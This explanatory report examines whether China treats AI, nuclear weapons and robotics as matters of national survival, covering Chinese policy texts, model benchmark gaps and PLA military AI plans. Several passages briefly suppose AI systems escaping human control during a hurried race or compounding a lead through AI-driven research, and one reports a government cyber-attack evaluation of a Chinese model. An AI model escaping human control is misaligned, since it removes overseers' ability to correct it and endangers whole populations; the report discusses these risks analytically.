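# US-China AI competition and the argument that AI, nuclear weapons and robotics are matters of national survival

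## What does it mean to say that a technology decides national survival?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 the US government has treated China as its chief strategic competitor. Some analysts, officials and company executives argue that China believes its survival depends on advanced AI, much as states came to believe about nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, and that the United States therefore has to race. They often include robotics in the same claim. The survival argument, in its general form, is that a state without a leading position in AI (or nuclear weapons, or robotics) could not defend itself or its political system, so it must accept almost any expense or risk to compete.

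The argument already affects domestic policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that critics of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

### The argument in five steps

1. A technology can decide whether a state is able to defend itself.
2. AI is such a technology.
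3. China's leaders believe that it is.
4. Because they believe it, they will not slow down.
5. Therefore the United States must stay ahead.

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes close to this reasoning. It argues that AI promises to change warfare more deeply than nuclear weapons did, that many decision-makers in both countries see themselves as locked in a struggle for advantage, and that the prospects for cooperation are poor. It concludes that the United States must pursue "decisive technical superiority".

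Steps 2 and 3 are independent. Step 2 concerns what AI can do for an army, an economy or a weapons laboratory, while step 3 concerns what a small number of people in Beijing think. AI could be decisive while China's leaders continue to treat it as a tool for factories and local government, or they could wrongly believe that it is decisive. The two steps therefore need different evidence, such as a test in which an AI model breaks into a computer network for step 2 and a speech by Xi Jinping for step 3. Even if Beijing were wrong to think AI decisive, it would direct money and armies according to that belief, and the United States would still face a rival that was arming.

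Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3 alone. A government that thought AI decisive might still slow down if it feared losing control of the technology or could verify that its rival was slowing too. Its choice also depends on exactly what its leaders believe. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the two governments agree that the country with the most powerful AI will hold power in the coming decades. But the US government wants the most capable system soonest, while the Chinese government wants AI in wide use across the economy, in forms that officials can monitor and steer.

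Even if China will not slow down, the claim in step 5 that the United States must stay ahead also assumes that it can, that a lead would make it safer, and that racing is less dangerous than the alternatives. Rendall and colleagues question all of this. They observe that at most one side can win a race, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. A race could also set off a war, or lead hurried developers to lose control of systems more capable than people.

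Some of the history in the CNAS report fits poorly with its conclusion about whether a lead brings safety. America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived, and a stalemate of several decades followed. Today, France has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia but does not need to match Russia's arsenal to deter an invasion. AI may or may not have a similar point beyond which more capability adds little, and we could not tell which from China's refusal to slow down.

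To fill the gap, CNAS adds the premise that near-equality with an uncooperative China would itself be dangerous, because both sides would lower their standards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead in a 2024 essay that a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States gained such a lead, and that Washington would choose to give up some of it for safety. They see little sign that Washington would make that choice.

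### Whose survival?

The word "survival" has at least three meanings in this debate. One is that the population stays alive. A large nuclear war threatens this, and so might an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control.

National survival can also mean that the state stays independent, with no other state able to conquer it or dictate its decisions. Poland lost its independence in 1795, when its neighbours divided the last of its territory, although most of its people survived.

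National survival can also mean the survival of the ruling party or the political system. In 1991 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and nobody invaded it, yet the Communist Party lost power and the union broke up. China's leaders count such dangers as security threats. VandeHei reports that in September 2026 the country's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI could threaten "political security". American speakers include the political system too. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a conversation between a Carnegie Endowment analyst and a former Pentagon policy chief, lists national interests from defence of the homeland to "our way of life".

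These aims can conflict. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that preserving the political system mattered more than the lives of the population. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials in an AI race would reason the same way and accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

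The claim that China sees AI as a matter of survival is incomplete unless we know whether the country's survival or the ruling party's is at stake. A party worried about its own rule has good reason to want AI that helps with censorship and surveillance, and to distrust AI it cannot control. It could have AI that meets both needs without being first in the world.

### Why nuclear weapons, AI and robots appear together

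Nuclear weapons belong in the group because they deter invasion. A state has a second-strike capability if it could answer a nuclear attack with weapons that survived it. Such a state is very hard to conquer, even if its army is weak. The weapons deter without being fired, and a fairly small force can be enough. CNAS notes that they have little use beyond deterrence. Whether AI resembles them in any of these respects is a separate question.

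AI does not deter anyone by itself, but it may strengthen every other capability a state has. Chivvis and Kahl discuss it as a general-purpose technology, one that comes to be used in nearly everything, as electricity did. On this view, AI adds to military strength partly indirectly, by making the economy more productive and speeding up the invention of drugs, energy sources, missiles, drones and ships. CNAS expects armed forces to use it for everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. The effect could still be slow. A better missile design is of little use until a factory builds the missile, and sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect procurement and production to hold back even brilliant ideas.

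Robotics gives AI physical force, in factories as well as on the battlefield, and it can replace scarce labour. Kahl says China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States, and thinks this is where China is best placed to pull ahead. VandeHei connects the robots to demography. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people. But the same article gives a youth unemployment rate of 19%, so China does not lack workers across the board today, and the shortage is largely a foreseeable future one. Of the three technologies, robotics has the weakest claim to decide survival if that means stopping an invasion next year. Its claim is stronger if survival means an ageing country keeping up its industry and army over several decades.

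### Frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

People who disagree about step 2 often have different kinds of AI in mind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. Writers use these terms loosely, and some treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it has already arrived.

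The most extreme version of step 2 assumes that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, possibly for good. In the usual account, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of research. If this cycle ran fast enough, a lead of a few months could grow too large for a rival to close. The leader might then learn to find enemy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile, and so neutralise the other side's nuclear deterrent.

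Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any advantage brief. Nobody has direct evidence either way, because nobody has built such a system.

A country several months behind is at a tolerable disadvantage if AI improves armies and economies gradually, but it could lose its independence if the research cycle can produce a decisive strategic advantage. Evidence that AI is militarily useful supports the modest claim much more than the extreme one, and the phrase "at almost any cost" depends on the extreme one.

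### The security dilemma and the kinds of race

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to defend itself make another feel less safe, so that both arm even if neither wants a war. For example, a country that fears an attack might move tanks toward its border to protect its towns. Its neighbor cannot tell whether the tanks are there to defend or to invade, so it moves its own tanks forward, and the first country then has more to fear than before.

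AI is likely to make the problem worse, because the other side's strength is harder to see. Satellites can count tanks, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count in this way, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A data centre that trains a medical model may look much like one that trains a military model.

The security dilemma helps to explain arms races, in which governments add weapons because their rivals do. An arms race has no set end point, though the parties may tire of it or agree to stop. A commercial race is a contest between firms for customers and revenue, and the runner-up can do very well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete in this way with each other as much as with any Chinese company. A race to invent something ends when someone succeeds, but the winner's advantage may not last. The United States tested an atomic bomb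 in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

"The AI race" can mean any of these. Chivvis and Kahl discuss five contests under that name:

- reaching the frontier of AI capability
- spreading AI through the domestic economy
- supplying AI to other countries
- bringing it into government, above all the national security agencies
- a race to the bottom, which Kahl says both countries should probably avoid

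Kahl calls competition with China "more verb than outcome", a process with no agreed end state. Kahl judges that the United States leads at the frontier, but that most of the other contests are much closer or already favour China. Much of the survival argument's urgency comes from the idea of inventing something first, but figures on market share or robot installations are evidence about a different kind of contest, which nobody wins permanently.

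### The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026

American models are clearly ahead of Chinese ones as of early December 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. These figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again.

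Estimates of the gap have changed a good deal within the year. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in July, after an earlier Kimi model, K3, beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. Part of the change since then comes from how the gap is measured. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train for. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download now or will soon be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the open-weight leader. 祁 thinks the new tests give a more accurate picture because they put more weight on long, independent work.

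The lag has been steadier when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

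Percentages give a different impression of the gap than months do. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, "the lowest on record". Both kinds of figure can be right, because if the best score on a test rises by 3% in seven months, a model 3% behind is also seven months behind.

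For national survival, a model's performance on dangerous tasks may matter more than its average over many tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. Both tests were preliminary, and the network had no active defenders.

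The United States has a larger lead over China in computing power than in AI models. Kahl estimated in late 2025 that the United States and its cloud companies held about 75% of the world's high-end AI computing and China about 15%, a gap in chips and computing that Kahl would measure in years. 祁 gives a reason the gap between models could also widen. The evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, the leader's advantage could keep growing, though 祁 finds too little evidence so far to say that such a gap has formed.

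## What do Chinese leaders and official documents say about AI and security?

Step 3 of the survival argument is that China's leaders think AI decides whether a state can defend itself. Outsiders cannot observe what those leaders think, so writers who make this claim usually quote a Chinese text. An official text is good evidence of what the government wants its officials to do, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believe. An unofficial text may not be evidence of either.

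### How much authority a statement has

The Communist Party directs the Chinese state, so statements by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, have the most authority. Formal documents from the Party's Central Committee or the State Council, the government's cabinet, come next, and lower officials have to act on them. In the notice that opens *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (State Council, 2017), for example, the cabinet tells every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan carefully.

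A minister's essay shows how one part of the government interprets the leadership's line. Ministers do not publish essays that contradict Xi, but they tend to write about their own ministry's work. The Party controls the state newspapers, but an ordinary news story or commentary does not commit the government to anything. Scholars and think-tank staff have less authority still, even when they know people in government.

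Foreign reports often blur the difference between official Chinese statements and remarks by people outside government. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported the remark with "China warns US" in the headline, but Gao holds no government post that would make it a statement of policy. Xi made a similar but much milder point in July 2026, when he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

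Much of what outsiders know about Xi's views on AI comes from study sessions of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Party. The Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At each session, an outside expert lectures on a single policy issue, and then Xi gives a speech. State media publish a summary that leaves out the leaders' questions and any disagreements. The sessions also send signals to lower officials and help with leaders' "image building", according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. DigiChina adds that official media often give much less detail in English than in Chinese.

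Even a high-level document may have little effect. Lis Siegel, who studies US-China AI relations at Oxford, described the 2017 plan on the podcast Computer Says Maybe as a "dreamy shopping list" with little substance on implementation. In Siegel's account, the central government announces a slogan, and provinces then compete for the money and favours attached to it. A provincial official who builds an AI industrial park may be thinking much more about a rival province than about the United States.

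### The 2017 plan

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) in July 2017. Foreign writers still cite it more often than any other text as proof of China's intentions.

The Chinese government plan in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and a strategic technology. It says the major developed countries are using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and that China must take the initiative because its own security situation has become more complex. The plan aims to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), use AI in national defence, and have military and civilian researchers share results.

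The drafters also expected AI to detect changes in what groups of people were thinking and feeling, early enough for officials to respond. They called its role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable", a stronger word than they used for its role in defence.

The plan's economic passages are longer and contain most of its numbers. It describes AI as a new engine of growth as the economy slowed and the population aged. It sets targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries reaching 10 trillion by 2030. It calls for the market to lead and for companies to choose the technical routes.

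The drafters admitted that China was far behind, citing a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and far too few top researchers. Siegel also says that China saw itself as the underdog in this period. A government in that position might well write an ambitious plan whether it wanted to dominate others or just to stop depending on them.

### Was the plan mistranslated as a bid for dominance?

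The dispute concerns two phrases. One is the goal for 2030, that China should become 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major", so the phrase could mean "the world's main AI innovation centre" or "a major world centre of AI innovation". English versions differ accordingly:

| Source | English wording of the 2030 goal |
|---|---|
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
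| The Diplomat | "the world's premier AI innovation center" |
| China Justice Observer | theory, technology and application will "generally be world-leading" |
| CSET | "the world's leading AI power" |

DigiChina's wording is a direct translation. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) uses a grander adjective, while China Justice Observer (2017) summarised a different part of the same sentence. The last version, from *China's Advanced AI Research* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a paraphrase. It changes the meaning most, because an innovation centre is a place where people invent things, while a power is a state that can make others do what it wants.

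Siegel thinks "a primary AI center" may be the more measured reading, but does not claim to settle the matter. Even on that reading the plan is ambitious, since in the same passage its drafters wanted China's AI to reach world-leading levels by 2030 and to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It is therefore accurate to say that China planned to lead in AI. Calling this goal "dominance" goes further, because the word implies holding others down, which is not among the plan's 2030 goals.

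The other disputed phrase is 通用人工智能. Chinese writers use it for AGI, but it can also mean the much less dramatic "general-purpose AI". CSET has argued that the 2017 plan announced an intent to build AGI. China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation publication, also argues that China's later AGI policy clearly follows from the plan. But the newsletter High Capacity points out that the phrase appears in the plan once, in passing, in an item about "data-driven" mathematical models and theories. Siegel summarises a similar argument by Carson Elmgren, who asks why a national bid for AGI would be buried in a list of basic research topics.

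Some specialists think the sceptics overcorrect. *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, lists mistaken beliefs about the Chinese term first among the myths it disputes. The term can be read both ways, so its meaning depends on context, and a single item in a research list is weak evidence of a national goal on either reading. The item shows that the government was willing to fund theoretical work on more general AI. The work Chinese laboratories have done since then is better evidence of whether anyone is trying to build AGI.

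### Xi at the Politburo in 2018 and 2025

Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to DigiChina's translation of the summary, he called AI an "important strategic handhold" (战略抓手) for gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition. He also compared it to the lead goose (头雁) in a flock, meaning that progress in AI would pull other industries forward.

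Most of the summary is about the economy and public services. China was moving from fast growth to what the Party calls high-quality growth, and Xi wanted AI to raise productivity. He listed uses in schools, hospitals, transport and elderly care. On security, he said that China should hold the core technologies "in our own hands", that the police and other public security bodies should use AI more, and that officials should keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xi did not discuss war in the published text.

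By the second session, on 25 April 2025, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for more than two years. Self-reliance (自立自强) was now in the headline. Xi told officials to focus on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a hardware and software system that China could control by itself (自主可控). He admitted that China was behind in places and told officials to "face disparities head-on".

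One line in Xinhua's summary resembles the language of a race. In CSET's translation, Xi spoke of what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", though the Chinese phrase, 赢得优势, can also mean simply to gain an advantage. He said this required breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, then turned to industry, finance, education and data. He also said that AI carried "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for new laws, technical monitoring and an early-warning system. High Capacity notes that he did not mention AGI.

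Xi was more worried about security in the 2025 session than in the 2018 one. In the published text, his worry was that China depended on foreign chips and software that a hostile government could cut off. This matters for the survival argument because a country can respond to that danger by making its own chips, even if its models are never the best in the world.

### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

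In August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus (人工智能+), a national programme to apply AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Defence is not among them, and security appears mainly under governance, which includes public safety, disaster response, law enforcement and control of the internet.

The programme's best-known numbers are for the adoption of intelligent devices, agents and other AI applications, which should reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* against taking these as quotas. She describes them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. High Capacity finds no direct reference to AGI in the programme.

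According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026), Xi called AI "epoch-making" and likened it to the industrial revolution and the early internet in January 2026, at his first formal meeting with ministers that year. He urged a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove the bottlenecks in Chinese technology. TechRadar took the story from another technology site, so the wording deserves less weight than an official transcript. Xi also warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, after some had built data centres that stood idle, and told them to adapt AI to local conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an unrestrained race.

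In March 2026 the government published the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for the economy and society until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. That is almost a ninefold increase, though VandeHei describes it as fivefold. The count shows that planners are paying attention to AI but doesn't explain why, and much of the increase must reflect the arrival of ChatGPT and its successors between the two plans.

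Chorzempa also noticed military metaphors. The planners wrote of "fierce international competition", of winning the "strategic initiative" and of storming heavily fortified positions. These phrases show a competitive mindset, but Party writers use military language for almost every large undertaking, including their campaign against rural poverty, which they also called a battle to storm fortifications.

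Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks the new plan is more security-driven than its 2021 predecessor, which treated chips and AI as parts of industrial modernisation. The new plan was written after several rounds of US export controls and puts far more stress on removing bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The aim of the security language is a supply that foreigners cannot interrupt. On growth, Triolo describes AI as the organising idea for a broad industrial transformation, with cheap computing for small firms and national collections of training data.

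Under the five-year plan, planners should encourage work on several AI technologies and "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The translation comes from *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post whose author first read the line as a commitment to AGI, then accepted a commenter's point that the term is ambiguous. The post notes that the topic gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. "Explore" (探索) is a weak verb by the standards of a Chinese plan, in which officials who want results write "accelerate" or "achieve breakthroughs". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but finds it equally telling that there are any. Whichever meaning the planners intended, the line keeps the option open and gives researchers permission to work on general AI.

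### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The speech is unusually valuable as evidence because the government released all of it, in English as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), whereas only summaries of the Politburo sessions had been released. Xi was also speaking to foreign guests, whom he hoped to win over to China's proposals for governing AI.

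Xi placed AI in a line of inventions that began with the steam engine, followed by electricity and the internet. He called it "a new engine of world economic growth" and said China's core smart-economy industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. He wanted AI to upgrade old industries and create new ones.

On security, Xi said AI should stay "always under human control", supported by laws, monitoring and emergency plans. He also treated security as a matter of fairness between states, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", meaning that they should not use security as a reason to restrict trade in AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) identifies this as a longstanding Chinese complaint. Its obvious target is American limits on chip sales. Xi had a clear interest in playing down the link between AI and national security before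 this audience, so we can infer little about his private views from his silence on military competition.

The passage on control is harder to explain as diplomacy alone. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Arcesati says it is Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised the danger at a Politburo session in January, when discussing future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, adds that Chinese leaders used to mention safety only briefly near the end of a speech, while Xi gave it substantial space this time.

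It is less clear what Xi means by control. Arcesati points out that the related word "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, described human control broadly, including the preservation of human judgment. The speech therefore doesn't prove that Xi fears a rogue superintelligence, but it does suggest that he has his own reason to slow down, which weakens step 4 of the survival argument.

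### Chen Yixin and the security of the Party

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which catches spies at home and gathers intelligence abroad. On 13 September 2026, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published his long essay on AI. In Cowhig's (2026) English translation, a blog post titled *2026*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates the same idea as a "new strategic battleground".

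This is the plainest statement of rivalry in the civilian texts, and someone making the survival argument could fairly quote it. Chen also wants the state to treat AI as a strategic industry and to mobilise resources nationwide. But he gives most attention to the threat to the Party's hold on power. He warns that "hostile forces" can use AI-written text, faked video and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a huge scale. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Chen wrote that such abuse could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security".

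The other dangers follow in China Daily's account:

- AI finds flaws in computer systems and helps to write malicious software, which could endanger critical infrastructure.
- Foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect state data and trade secrets, and careless Chinese users send them more by typing sensitive material into foreign AI products.
- Some countries cite national security to restrict access to advanced technology.
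- The technology is developing faster than laws and regulators can follow.
- In war, algorithms increasingly determine how accurate strikes are and may affect who wins.

War comes last in that account and gets one sentence. Order and length are only rough evidence of priority, but independent readers reached the same view of the essay. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a French commentary that accompanies a translation, concludes that the Party worries most about its control of politics. Bloomberg likewise places "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" at the top of the list. VandeHei describes the fear as one of AI turning against the regime, but this wording could mislead because Chen writes mostly about people using AI against the Party rather than AI systems rebelling by themselves.

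The essay also reflects its author's job. His ministry hunts spies and subversives, so he would probably see a threat from them in any new technology, whereas the minister of defence might have put war first. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary of an earlier ministry article, lists data theft, cyber-attacks, economic security and military security, followed by unspecified "other risks". If that summary reflects the article fairly, the ministry has since given political security much more prominence.

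Chen's order of priorities also has a basis in doctrine. Near the start, he tells officials to "unwaveringly implement a holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观), a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014. It defines national security more broadly than many countries do, where the term chiefly means protection against foreign armies, spies and terrorists. Xi's first list had eleven kinds of security, including economic, cultural and ecological security, and officials have since added AI. The doctrine treats political security, meaning the rule of the Communist Party and the political system it runs, as the root of all the others.

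In almost every text above, a claim that AI matters to national security may therefore be about an invasion, but it may equally be about a shortage of chips or a rumour on social media. The Party also considers its own rule necessary for the country's safety, so it treats a threat to either as a threat to both. In that sense Chen does describe a danger to survival, namely the regime's.

But his remedies do not fit the survival argument very well. To counter the political danger, he proposes stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, closer coordination between departments and faster legislation. These measures would increase control over AI, and some would slow developers down. He does call for more research on chips and basic software, because he also fears dependence on foreign suppliers.

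### Does any official text speak of survival, or join AI to nuclear weapons and robots?

Xi, the State Council and Chen never write in these texts that China's survival depends on AI. They repeatedly use the words "strategic", "initiative", "self-reliance" and "controllable". They compare AI to steam engines, electricity, the internet or the industrial revolution, all of which made countries richer over decades, rather than to the atomic bomb.

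They also do not present AI, nuclear weapons and robotics together as matters of national survival. Two passages come closest. In his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, Xi listed tasks for modernising the armed forces, and one sentence includes both strategic deterrence, which rests mainly on nuclear weapons, and unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Xi does not say that the country's survival depends on any of these tasks. The 15th Five-Year Plan, according to Triolo, places embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or drones) in the same tier as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion, which is included as a future source of electricity.

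Analysts, therefore, are the ones grouping AI, nuclear weapons and robotics together, and some of the strongest language about AI is also theirs. Arcesati writes that Beijing frames AI as "the ultimate weapon in international competition". The phrase is Arcesati's interpretation, but after two or three retellings it could easily be mistaken for a Chinese quotation. Analysts may still have good reasons to group the three technologies, such as what the Chinese armed forces are buying, but they would then be drawing on China's actions rather than its statements and would need evidence of those actions.

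Chinese leaders may believe that AI is a matter of national survival without saying so in public. The Party publishes little of what its leaders discuss, and a government that thought AI decisive might prefer to keep quiet about it. But Chinese leaders do make sweeping statements about technology and security. An official textbook on Xi's ideas about cyber power quotes him as saying, "Without cybersecurity, there is no national security." He has had many occasions since 2017 to say the same of AI, to Chinese officials as well as foreigners, but he has not done so in the published record of his main speeches on the subject.

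## How does China plan to use AI and robots in war and industry, and how far has it got?

Xi Jinping's published speeches on AI are mostly about the economy, but Chinese officers write about AI as a way to win wars. In 2026 a commentator in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare. According to the South China Morning Post, the commentator thought that the war against Iran had proved AI's military value and that the PLA had to adopt it quickly to gain an advantage in future wars. PLA Daily prints nothing without official approval, so its articles are good evidence of the military's public position, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has bought or whether it works.

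### How intelligentized warfare would work

Chinese planners describe military modernisation in three stages. An army first acquires modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, then connects them through computer networks, and finally uses AI to handle the data and automate some of the weapons. The PLA calls war at the last stage intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that China had decided in 2020 to pursue all three stages at once.

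The PLA has published no official account of how it would fight such a war, and Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, calls its definitions purposefully vague. Outsiders infer its thinking from articles by officers and military academics. Iida (2022), a Japanese study of this debate, identifies two main expectations, that officers and AI would make decisions together and that unmanned systems would do most of the fighting while people withdrew from the front line.

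Suppose the PLA wanted to hit a warship approaching Taiwan. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Sensors gather data. A satellite photographs a stretch of ocean, a receiver picks up a radio transmission, and a drone films something on the horizon.
2. Software fuses the data. It works out whether the photograph, the transmission and the film all come from the same ship, and estimates where that ship is heading.
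3. A decision aid proposes actions. It might recommend one of several missile units, or advise waiting for a better view, and an officer chooses.
4. Missiles or unmanned systems carry out the attack. The sensors then check the damage, and the process starts again.

Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain (杀伤链). Speed matters because a ship moving at 30 knots will be 55 kilometres away an hour after the satellite sees it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, dated January 2024 to July 2025. It found that the articles' writers mostly wanted AI to make kill chains faster, cheaper and able to handle more targets. The other common subject was logistics, including warehouses, transport and repairs.

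### War as a contest between systems

PLA theorists see modern war as a contest between two systems of sensors, networks, weapons and supplies. An American aircraft carrier, for example, depends on satellites, refuelling aircraft, data links and supply ships. As Stokes explains the theory, these connections give the US military its strength, but an enemy can also attack them. China could make the carrier nearly useless without sinking it by blinding the satellites or jamming its communications. The PLA calls this approach "system destruction warfare".

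AI looks decisive in this theory because the weak points change during the battle. Finding them requires collecting and comparing huge amounts of data faster than human staff could. A force that did this better might defeat one with better ships and more experienced crews, so the idea appeals to a military that considers itself behind. Bresnick quotes Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of China's top military body, who called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a racing driver might on a bend.

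The theory explains why officers want AI, but it does not prove that AI will be decisive. An army that relies on AI to connect its forces has the same weak points it hopes to attack in its enemy. Chinese writers worry that an attacker could tamper with their algorithms or cut their networks.

The theory also concerns winning a war against the United States, most likely over Taiwan. This is a narrower goal than national survival, because China could lose such a war and remain an independent state with nuclear weapons, although defeat might well endanger the Party's rule.

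### What the PLA has asked for and bought

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the most recent large study of Chinese military purchasing. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They examined the requests concerned with command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most of those for robots and vehicles for later work.

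The requests cover every step of the kill chain. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, combine satellite and drone images, and calculate the orbits of satellites precisely enough to track them. One unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The many requests for tools to find ships and submarines match a known Chinese worry about American submarines, which are quieter than China's and could be very important in a war over Taiwan.

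Other requests had little to do with fighting the United States. The PLA sought cameras that recognise masked faces, tools for recovering deleted data from phones, and portable systems for making deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) for use in Tibet. Some of this is ordinary security for military bases. The rest fits the concern with political security in Chen Yixin's essay and suggests that the Party wants military AI partly to protect its rule.

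Most of the budgets were small, and many of the deadlines were only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying many prototypes and does not expect all of them to work. They found no requests for major weapons, and they cannot tell which projects produced something soldiers now use.

Contract awards give a better idea of the money involved. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 with a stated price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so the known AI contracts are a tiny part of it. But the number of awards rose by about a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

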